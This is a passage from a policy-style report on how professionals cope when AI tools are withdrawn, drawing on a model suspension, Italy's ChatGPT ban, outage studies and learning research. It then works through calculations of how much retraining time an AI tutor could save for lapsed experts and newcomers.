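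The switch made little visible difference. Hua compared Fable 5 users with 8,908 programmers who had never used it. Having Fable 5 raised the share of changes that projects accepted within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 1.4 to a rise of 4.3. The former Fable users proposed 5.0 changes a day during the suspension, up from 4.8 before the model's release. After it came back, they credited it in only 27% of their changes.

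Acceptance is a weak measure of quality because most of these programmers were approving their own work. In a sample of 2,019 changes, 95% of acceptances came from the programmer who had written the change. The acceptance rate was already above 90% before Fable 5 existed, which left little room for improvement. The older model might therefore have produced worse code without affecting Hua's figures.

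The suspension provides almost no evidence about lost skills, because three days is too short to forget a trade and these programmers replaced one AI with another. It does support the earlier prediction that people in a partial withdrawal would hand the work to an older model instead of relearning it. A tutor would be needed mainly where managers trusted an older model to teach but not to do the work, for instance because the work required access to live systems.

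The security specialists interviewed in IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?* recommend that companies prepare to switch. One suggests using a mix of the newest, older and open-weight models, and another suggests building systems that let a company replace one model with another. These measures protect the work, but they don't make people better able to do it themselves.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

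Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late that month. Two teams used GitHub records to compare Italian programmers with those in neighbouring countries and reached different conclusions.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied the first four working days after programmers lost access to AI. Experienced programmers' overall output did not clearly change, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers did more and better work than before, and in the first two days they were about 10% more likely to produce anything. An earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that output fell by about half for two working days. The large change between versions is a reason not to rely much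 on either figure.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 programmers for four months, including the whole ban. During the ban, output in Italy fell by 6.4%, mostly among less experienced programmers, then returned to its earlier level. Uptake of new programming languages also fell by 8.4%. This study is a better guide to the effects of losing access than the four-day one, because a programmer can easily get through four days on work that is nearly finished.

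The drop in new languages suggests that some programmers had been using ChatGPT to learn, which is encouraging for the proposal. But someone can use a new language with a chatbot's help without being able to write it alone, and Bonabi and colleagues did not test whether these programmers could write the languages unaided.

Both studies probably understate what a general withdrawal would do, because Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location, and had GitHub Copilot, an AI tool made for coding. Investors seem to have expected serious harm. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that during the ban, Italian firms whose work was more exposed to the technology lost about 9% of their market value relative to less exposed firms.

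### Waiting for the AI to come back

Shorter interruptions happen all the time. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, lists 5,868 outages at 30 AI suppliers in 2025 and 2026, including 709 at makers of general models that lasted between an hour and a day. Stock investors trade less when ChatGPT is down, according to Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*

Wu studied people who write automatic trading programs for Ethereum, a public blockchain. Its records show both when someone releases a new program and when existing programs trade. On the day of an eight-hour AI outage, about a third fewer accounts than usual released a new program. The number was just as low two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs that were already running traded as usual.

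These programmers apparently waited for the AI to come back instead of writing the code by hand, which makes sense if the outage will last only a few hours. Waiting wouldn't work in a general withdrawal of AI. The first weeks might still look calm, because software that an AI had written could keep running, but problems would start when somebody had to change it.

People also postpone work when they know they will be without AI for several days. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, to do without chatbots for four working days and keep a diary. They went back to search engines, which they now found laborious, and some put tasks off until the study was over or dropped them. Others accepted lower standards, such as imperfect English in an email to a professor. A junior developer described himself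 as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Several felt that the work was more their own, and two found that colleagues helped them more than a chatbot would have.

Customer-support workers coped better. Wu cites research in which workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept up their faster pace when it failed. The assistant suggested replies, and the workers decided what to send. After one month, they were hardly faster during an outage than before they had the assistant. After three months they were clearly faster, but only if they had followed its suggestions closely from the start.

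An outage shows how well people work without AI, so this is some of the best evidence that they can learn a job from an AI while doing it. But the evidence is imprecise, because outages were rare and lasted a few hours at most, and a shorter chat doesn't always mean a better answer. The workers also had to read each suggestion and choose whether to use it, whereas a programmer can have an AI write a whole program without reading any of it.

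None of these interruptions came close to the situation the proposal is meant for:

| Case | How long people were without it | How long it had existed | What they could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 19 days | 3 days | Older Claude models |
| ChatGPT in Italy | About four weeks | About four months | Copilot, or ChatGPT through a private network |
| Outages in Wu's study | Hours | Varied | Other suppliers' models |
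| Diary study | Four working days | About three years | Search engines and colleagues |

### Reluctance to work without AI

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, discovered by accident how much some programmers dislike working without AI. In August 2025 it began an experiment in which experienced programmers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. More programmers declined to take part than in a similar experiment METR ran earlier that year, because they did not want to do half their work without AI, though METR does not say how many. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which it thinks was a smaller reason.

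Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI.

The programmers had a median of ten years' experience, so most of them must have once worked without these tools. METR's findings show that they were unwilling to work that way again, not that they were unable to. A retraining course that relied on volunteers would probably miss the people who depended most on AI, and those who came would tend to bring their easier problems.

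Many younger people may never acquire the skills. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online maths platform. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to solve by moving things on the screen. In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent learning word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27% among college students and 31% among high school students, but did not detectably change among ten-year-olds.

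The researchers then looked at supervised tests of what college students had retained. The odds of answering a word problem correctly had fallen by 25% relative to graph problems, with a plausible range of 2% to 44%. For a student who would otherwise have had a 60% chance of getting the problem right, that means a chance of about 53%.

Rismanchian and colleagues could not see who had used AI, and their records of studying and testing came from separate datasets. But in unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85%. It is hard to think of a cause other than AI that would lower supervised scores and raise unsupervised ones. If the same is happening in the training of accountants and nurses, workplaces will have fewer lapsed experts to retrain after a crisis and more newcomers, who have no earlier learning to draw on.

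### Replacing one dependence with another

An AI tutor can seem like an odd way to treat dependence on AI. People who dislike working alone may rely on the tutor just as they relied on the old system, and they may lose access to it just as suddenly.

The Fable 5 suspension gives some support to this objection. Users fell back on a model from the same company, and it kept running only because the order named just two other models. Anthropic's investigation found that Opus 4.8 and several other weaker models could identify the same software flaws. Every model it tested, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit code. If the government had based its order on what a model could do, it would have had the same grounds for suspending the older models. The order also cut off users in every country, so a hospital in Norway could lose its AI tutor because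 of a dispute in Washington.

A stored copy of another company's model would avoid some of these problems, but an order to switch off private machines would make that copy unusable too.

The best reply is that each learner needs a tutor only for a while. A nurse who relies on AI to check doses needs it on every shift, but one who has relearned how to check them, and has passed an unaided test, can still do so if the authorities shut down the tutor. A nurse who was only halfway through the course would keep whatever they had learned by then.

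This is true only if the tutor helps less as the learner improves. In the first week, the tutor might respond to every mistake. In the second, it might wait until the nurse has tried to find the mistake alone, and in the third, it might comment only after a full set of charts. The trials of chatbot tutors described earlier did not reduce help in stages, so a manager would have to guess at the pace and adjust it.

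A weekly test with the tutor switched off would be a better basis for adjusting the tutor than learners' own impressions, which the Turkish trial showed to be unreliable. The manager could also use the results to judge how well the ward would cope if it lost the tutor that day.

The course also needs an end date. The trading programmers and the diary-keepers put work off because they expected the AI to return, and a learner who expects to keep the tutor has less reason to remember what it teaches. Those who are not ready in time could continue under a colleague's supervision or get one extension, but someone other than the learner should decide.

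An organisation finds it harder to stop needing the tutor than any one learner does, because staff leave and their replacements start from the beginning. If every new nurse spends a month with the tutor, the ward depends on it permanently, although no single nurse does. To end that dependence, the first nurses to finish would have to teach the next group, which takes time away from patients. Everyone would also need refreshers on rare emergencies, but a simulator or a stored quiz could provide those.

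### Rehearsing work without AI

An organisation can find out how much it depends on AI before a crisis by temporarily switching the AI off. One proposal would have chemical plants show they can run safely for 72 hours without it. Each plant would write down what should trigger a switch to manual control, such as faulty sensor data or valves that keep swinging back and forth. Operators at the console could then switch the AI off without waiting for the specialists who maintain it. The plant would also set a time limit, perhaps 30 minutes, for bringing the equipment under stable manual control, and time its crews against it. After the AI is switched back on, it would only give advice at first, and the crew would compare that advice with its own decisions.

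The proposal includes an imagined exercise at a distillation column that an AI has been optimising for three years. The crew expects to stabilise the column within 15 to 30 minutes but takes considerably longer, and a junior operator realises that he or she has only seen it run without the AI in training slides. The plant at Yokkaichi could run a real drill like this, since its operators can still switch their program off. If they were as efficient as they used to be, they would use about two-thirds more steam than the program during the drill. That seems worth it to learn whether they can still do the job.

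One such drill a year is probably too few, given how much pilots' manual flying depends on recent practice. An hour of manual control every few weeks would probably maintain operators' skills better than three days each spring, though the longer drill would reveal problems that an hour could not, such as tired crews and a night shift with no experienced operators.

Cyberattacks have given hospitals unplanned practice at working without their computers. The near-mistake with medication at Ascension happened partly because the hospital had lost its old arrangements for handling paper orders. A drill on a single ward would not reveal this kind of gap unless the pharmacy and the laboratory also worked on paper.

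METR's experiment was in effect a rehearsal for losing AI too, and it shows how staff can make the results look better than they should. Staff who choose which tasks to do without AI will tend to leave out the ones they can no longer manage. A manager should pick the tasks at random and count unfinished tasks as well as mistakes.

A short drill can also miss problems because people postpone tasks until it ends. Seventy-two hours may be enough to test whether a plant stays safe, but the diary-keepers put off tasks for longer than that, and the accounting firm's errors were found only months after it dropped its software. For office work, a firm could have its accountants handle a few clients' accounts without AI for a whole reporting year. Those who struggled could then relearn the work with a tutor while the AI still met the other clients' deadlines.

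## How much retraining time a tutor could save: a worked calculation

Nobody seems to have timed people relearning a job they had handed to an AI, with and without a tutor, so planners have to estimate the saving. A simple way to do this is to split retraining into two parts. Instruction is the time people spend learning what to do and why, and a tutor might speed it up. Supervised shifts, simulator sessions and certification take about the same time however people were taught. This gives:

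T = F + I ÷ s

Here T is the total retraining time, F is the part a tutor can't shorten, I is how long instruction would take without a tutor, and s is how many times faster people learn with one. The tutor saves I − I ÷ s, which is always less than I. If a job needs 20 weeks of supervised practice and 5 weeks of instruction, even a perfect tutor can't save more than 5 weeks.

### A newcomer and a lapsed expert

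Suppose a newcomer needs 40 weeks to learn a job, half of which is instruction. A tutor that doubles the speed of learning cuts the instruction from 20 weeks to 10 and the total to 30. A lapsed expert who needs only 30% of the original time (savings of 70%) would need 12 weeks without the tutor. If half of that is also instruction, the same tutor cuts the total to 9 weeks.

Someone also has to check the tutor. If nobody did so before the crisis and learners have to wait two weeks for the check, the expert needs 11 weeks, only one week less than without a tutor. The newcomer still saves eight weeks.

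| Speed of learning (s) | Newcomer | Lapsed expert | Lapsed expert, with two weeks of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tutor | 40 weeks | 12 weeks | No checking needed |
| 1.25 | 36 weeks | 10.8 weeks | 12.8 weeks |
| 1.5 | 33.3 weeks | 10 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 2 | 30 weeks | 9 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 3 | 26.7 weeks | 8 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Instant learning | 20 weeks | 6 weeks | 8 weeks |

If experts have to wait for the tutor to be checked, it must teach more than 1.5 times as fast to save them any time. A plant could avoid most of this delay by starting experts on supervised shifts while others check the tutor.

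The value of s can also be below 1. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers learned less with an AI assistant than without one, in almost the same time. If s were 0.8, the lapsed expert would need 13.5 weeks even without the checking.

The share of retraining time spent on instruction matters as much as the speed of instruction. Someone who once knew the job well may need little explanation and a lot of practice. If only 3 of the expert's 12 weeks were instruction, doubling its speed would save a week and a half, and two weeks of waiting would more than cancel that saving.

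### Hours that the law fixes

Some of the fixed part is a legal requirement. An operator at an American nuclear power plant has to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, operators who fall short must spend at least 40 hours on shift under another operator's direction before resuming their duties. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and the shift handover procedures. The plant must also certify that the operator's qualifications are current.

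For someone who has been away for a few months, F is therefore at least one working week, which no tutor can shorten. A longer absence could take much longer to make up for, because a licence expires after six years, or sooner if the plant decides that the operator no longer needs it. A plant that let licences expire after an AI took over would probably have to license its old operators again as new applicants.

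The minimum for newcomers can be far longer. In the European Union, *Directive 2005/36/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005) requires general nurses to complete at least three years of study or 4,600 hours of training, at least half of it clinical and at least a third theoretical. A tutor might help student nurses learn more in that time, but they couldn't qualify sooner.

During a crisis, a government could accept exam results in place of required hours of theory. If half of the 4,600 hours were theory and a tutor doubled the speed of learning it, training would fall by a quarter, to 3,450 hours. The directive already lets countries grant partial exemptions to people who have done part of an equivalent course, which might help some half-trained workers. A qualified nurse who only has to relearn paper charting wouldn't have to repeat the 4,600 hours.

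### How much faster a tutor might teach

The closest thing to a direct measurement of s comes from a statistics course at Carnegie Mellon University. In *The Open Learning Initiative*, Lovett, Meyer and Thille (2008) tested an online version of the course whose exercises gave students hints and feedback on their mistakes. They randomly chose 22 of 68 volunteers to take this version in 8 weeks, with two classes a week. The comparison group of 42 took the ordinary course in 15 weeks, with four classes a week.

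Both groups did about equally well on the final exam. On a separate test of statistical reasoning, the online group improved from 55% to 73% and the ordinary group only from 50% to 53%. Measured in weeks, s was about 1.9.

The value of s was probably higher when measured in hours. Students in both groups reported studying for well under three hours a week outside class. If they studied for 2.5 hours a week, the online group spent about 33 hours on the whole course and the ordinary group about 88, so s was about 2.6. The figure in hours is the better guide for a plant that retrains people full time, because its staff have no spare time in the week for a faster course to take up.

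This was a small trial of the researchers' own course. The teacher also used the software's reports to plan each class around what students found difficult, so the trial tested the software and the teacher together. Lovett and colleagues invited students back five to seven months after their courses ended, but only 11 came, too few to show whether the faster learners forgot sooner.

Education Week (2012) describes a more modest result, in which students in a partly online statistics course spent two fewer hours a week in class than those in an ordinary course and did just as well. They apparently spent half an hour more studying on their own, though. If the ordinary course took eight hours a week in total, s would be about 1.2.

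The Digital Tutor course took 16 weeks and the classroom training took 35, a ratio of about 2.2. That ratio may underestimate the time a tutor could save, because the Navy fixed the length of the tutor course, and sailors who only had to match the classroom graduates could have stopped earlier. Fletcher and Morrison report that after four weeks with an unfinished version of the tutor, sailors scored higher on a written test than graduates of a self-paced course that took about ten weeks.

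But the ratio could also be too high. The last 16 of the 35 classroom weeks prepared sailors for civilian certificates, often with Microsoft and Cisco materials, so the two courses had partly different aims. The tutor's students also had daily help from human instructors.

A value of about 2 therefore seems possible for a carefully built course with good teachers. There is no such evidence for a stored chatbot and a few manuals, so a hospital that has only these would be wiser to plan on 1.25.

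### Why standard deviations don't convert into weeks

Most trials of chatbot tutors don't give a value for s because they compare test scores rather than the time people need to reach a standard. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same time limit to separate how much students learn per hour from how many hours they choose to study.

Converting the result into time requires an assumption about how the rate of learning changes during the session. Students without AI gained about 1 SD, and access to AI added 0.28 SD. If people learned at a steady rate, s would be 1.28, and students with AI could have matched the others in about 26 minutes instead of 33. If learning slows during the session, the last 0.28 SD takes longer to gain than the first, so s would be higher.

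The same improvement in scores can save much more time late in a course than early on. Suppose a tutor raises trainees' scores by 0.3 SD. Early in the course, when trainees normally gain 0.1 SD a week, that equals three weeks of normal training. Near the end, when they gain 0.02 SD a week, it equals fifteen weeks.

The calculation becomes unreliable when normal progress is close to zero. RAND's *Research Rigor Is Undermined by Translating Into Years of Learning* (2019) gives an example from a school programme that lowered 16- and 17-year-olds' reading scores by 0.20 SD. One method converted this loss into −276 years of learning, and another into +37. Despite its plus sign, the second figure means that the students lost as much in one year as the comparison group would have lost in 37. Even the most stable result, a gain of 0.10 SD among younger pupils, ranged from 5 to 15 weeks. The years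 of progress claimed for Gemini in Sierra Leone deserve the same caution.

Researchers at the University at Buffalo think a conversion can still be useful if it accounts for how fast children normally learn at each age. They could draw on American surveys that followed pupils for years. No comparable records seem to exist for nurses relearning to chart on paper, but a trial could avoid the problem by recording how long each nurse takes to pass the same unaided test.

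### Training more people at once

An AI tutor can shorten a retraining programme even if nobody learns faster, because it can let a few instructors teach more people at a time. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, human tutors who checked an AI's drafts could teach more students at once. The accelerated course at Carnegie Mellon needed 16 class meetings instead of 60.

Suppose a plant has to retrain 60 lapsed operators, each of whom needs six weeks of instruction and then six weeks of supervised practice. Its instructors can teach 12 people at a time on their own, or all 60 with an AI tutor. The table shows how many weeks it takes until the last operator is ready, depending on how many can practise under supervision at once.

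| Arrangement | 10 practice places | 30 practice places |
|---|---|---|
| No tutor | 42 weeks | 36 weeks |
| Tutor doubles speed, still 12 learners at a time | 39 weeks | 21 weeks |
| Tutor teaches all 60 at once, at normal speed | 42 weeks | 18 weeks |
| Tutor teaches all 60 at once, at double speed | 39 weeks | 15 weeks |

With only ten practice places, teaching everyone at once saves no time, because all 60 operators finish their instruction in week 6 and most then wait months for a place on the simulator or beside a supervisor. With 30 places, teaching everyone at once halves the total retraining time, which is a bigger saving than doubling the speed of learning would give.

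The plant should therefore count its simulators and supervisors before it invests in a tutor. The tutor might help the plant most by freeing instructors from explaining the basics so that they can supervise practice. The plant could also run short of computers. If each of the small desktop machines described earlier can serve five learners at a time, 60 people studying at the same time would need twelve.

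### When learners are also needed at work

The calculations so far assume that people can retrain full time, but during a withdrawal the same people may have to keep the plant running. If a lapsed expert can spare only one day a week for instruction, six weeks of full-time instruction takes 30 weeks. Supervised practice still takes six weeks, because the expert is doing real work on those shifts. A tutor that doubles the speed of learning cuts the total from 36 weeks to 21. It saves the same 15 working days as before, now spread over 15 weeks.

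*SkillChain-Gym* (Sanoja, 2026) simulated this conflict in a small factory with four workers and two products. Each hour of training took an hour away from production. Skills faded without training, and workers could make a product only if their skill was above a set level. In some runs, the factory suddenly had to make a new product that required a skill nobody had.

If the factory began training only when the new product arrived, it usually needed a little spare capacity to recover. When demand took up all 30 hours of production capacity per shift, 47 of 50 runs ended before the factory had cleared its extra backlog. With one spare hour per shift, this happened in 12 runs, and with two spare hours, in only one. A plant that has cut its staff to the minimum because an AI does most of the work could have the same trouble clearing its backlog.

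When the change came as a surprise, training a few people beforehand worked better than waiting. A plan with 40 hours of training in the first five shifts cost less in at least 47 of 50 runs. Tripling those hours nearly tripled the total cost, because the extra training took workers away from production. When the factory knew about the new product in advance, it did at least as well by waiting and training people just in time.

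Sanoja had designed the early training around the skills the factory might need, an advantage a real plant wouldn't have. The simulation also wasn't based on data from real workers, so its two spare hours can't be used to decide how many a real plant should keep. All the simulated workers learned at the same speed. A faster tutor would presumably have helped more of the factories catch up, but a factory with no spare hours would still have had to stop some production before its workers could use the tutor.
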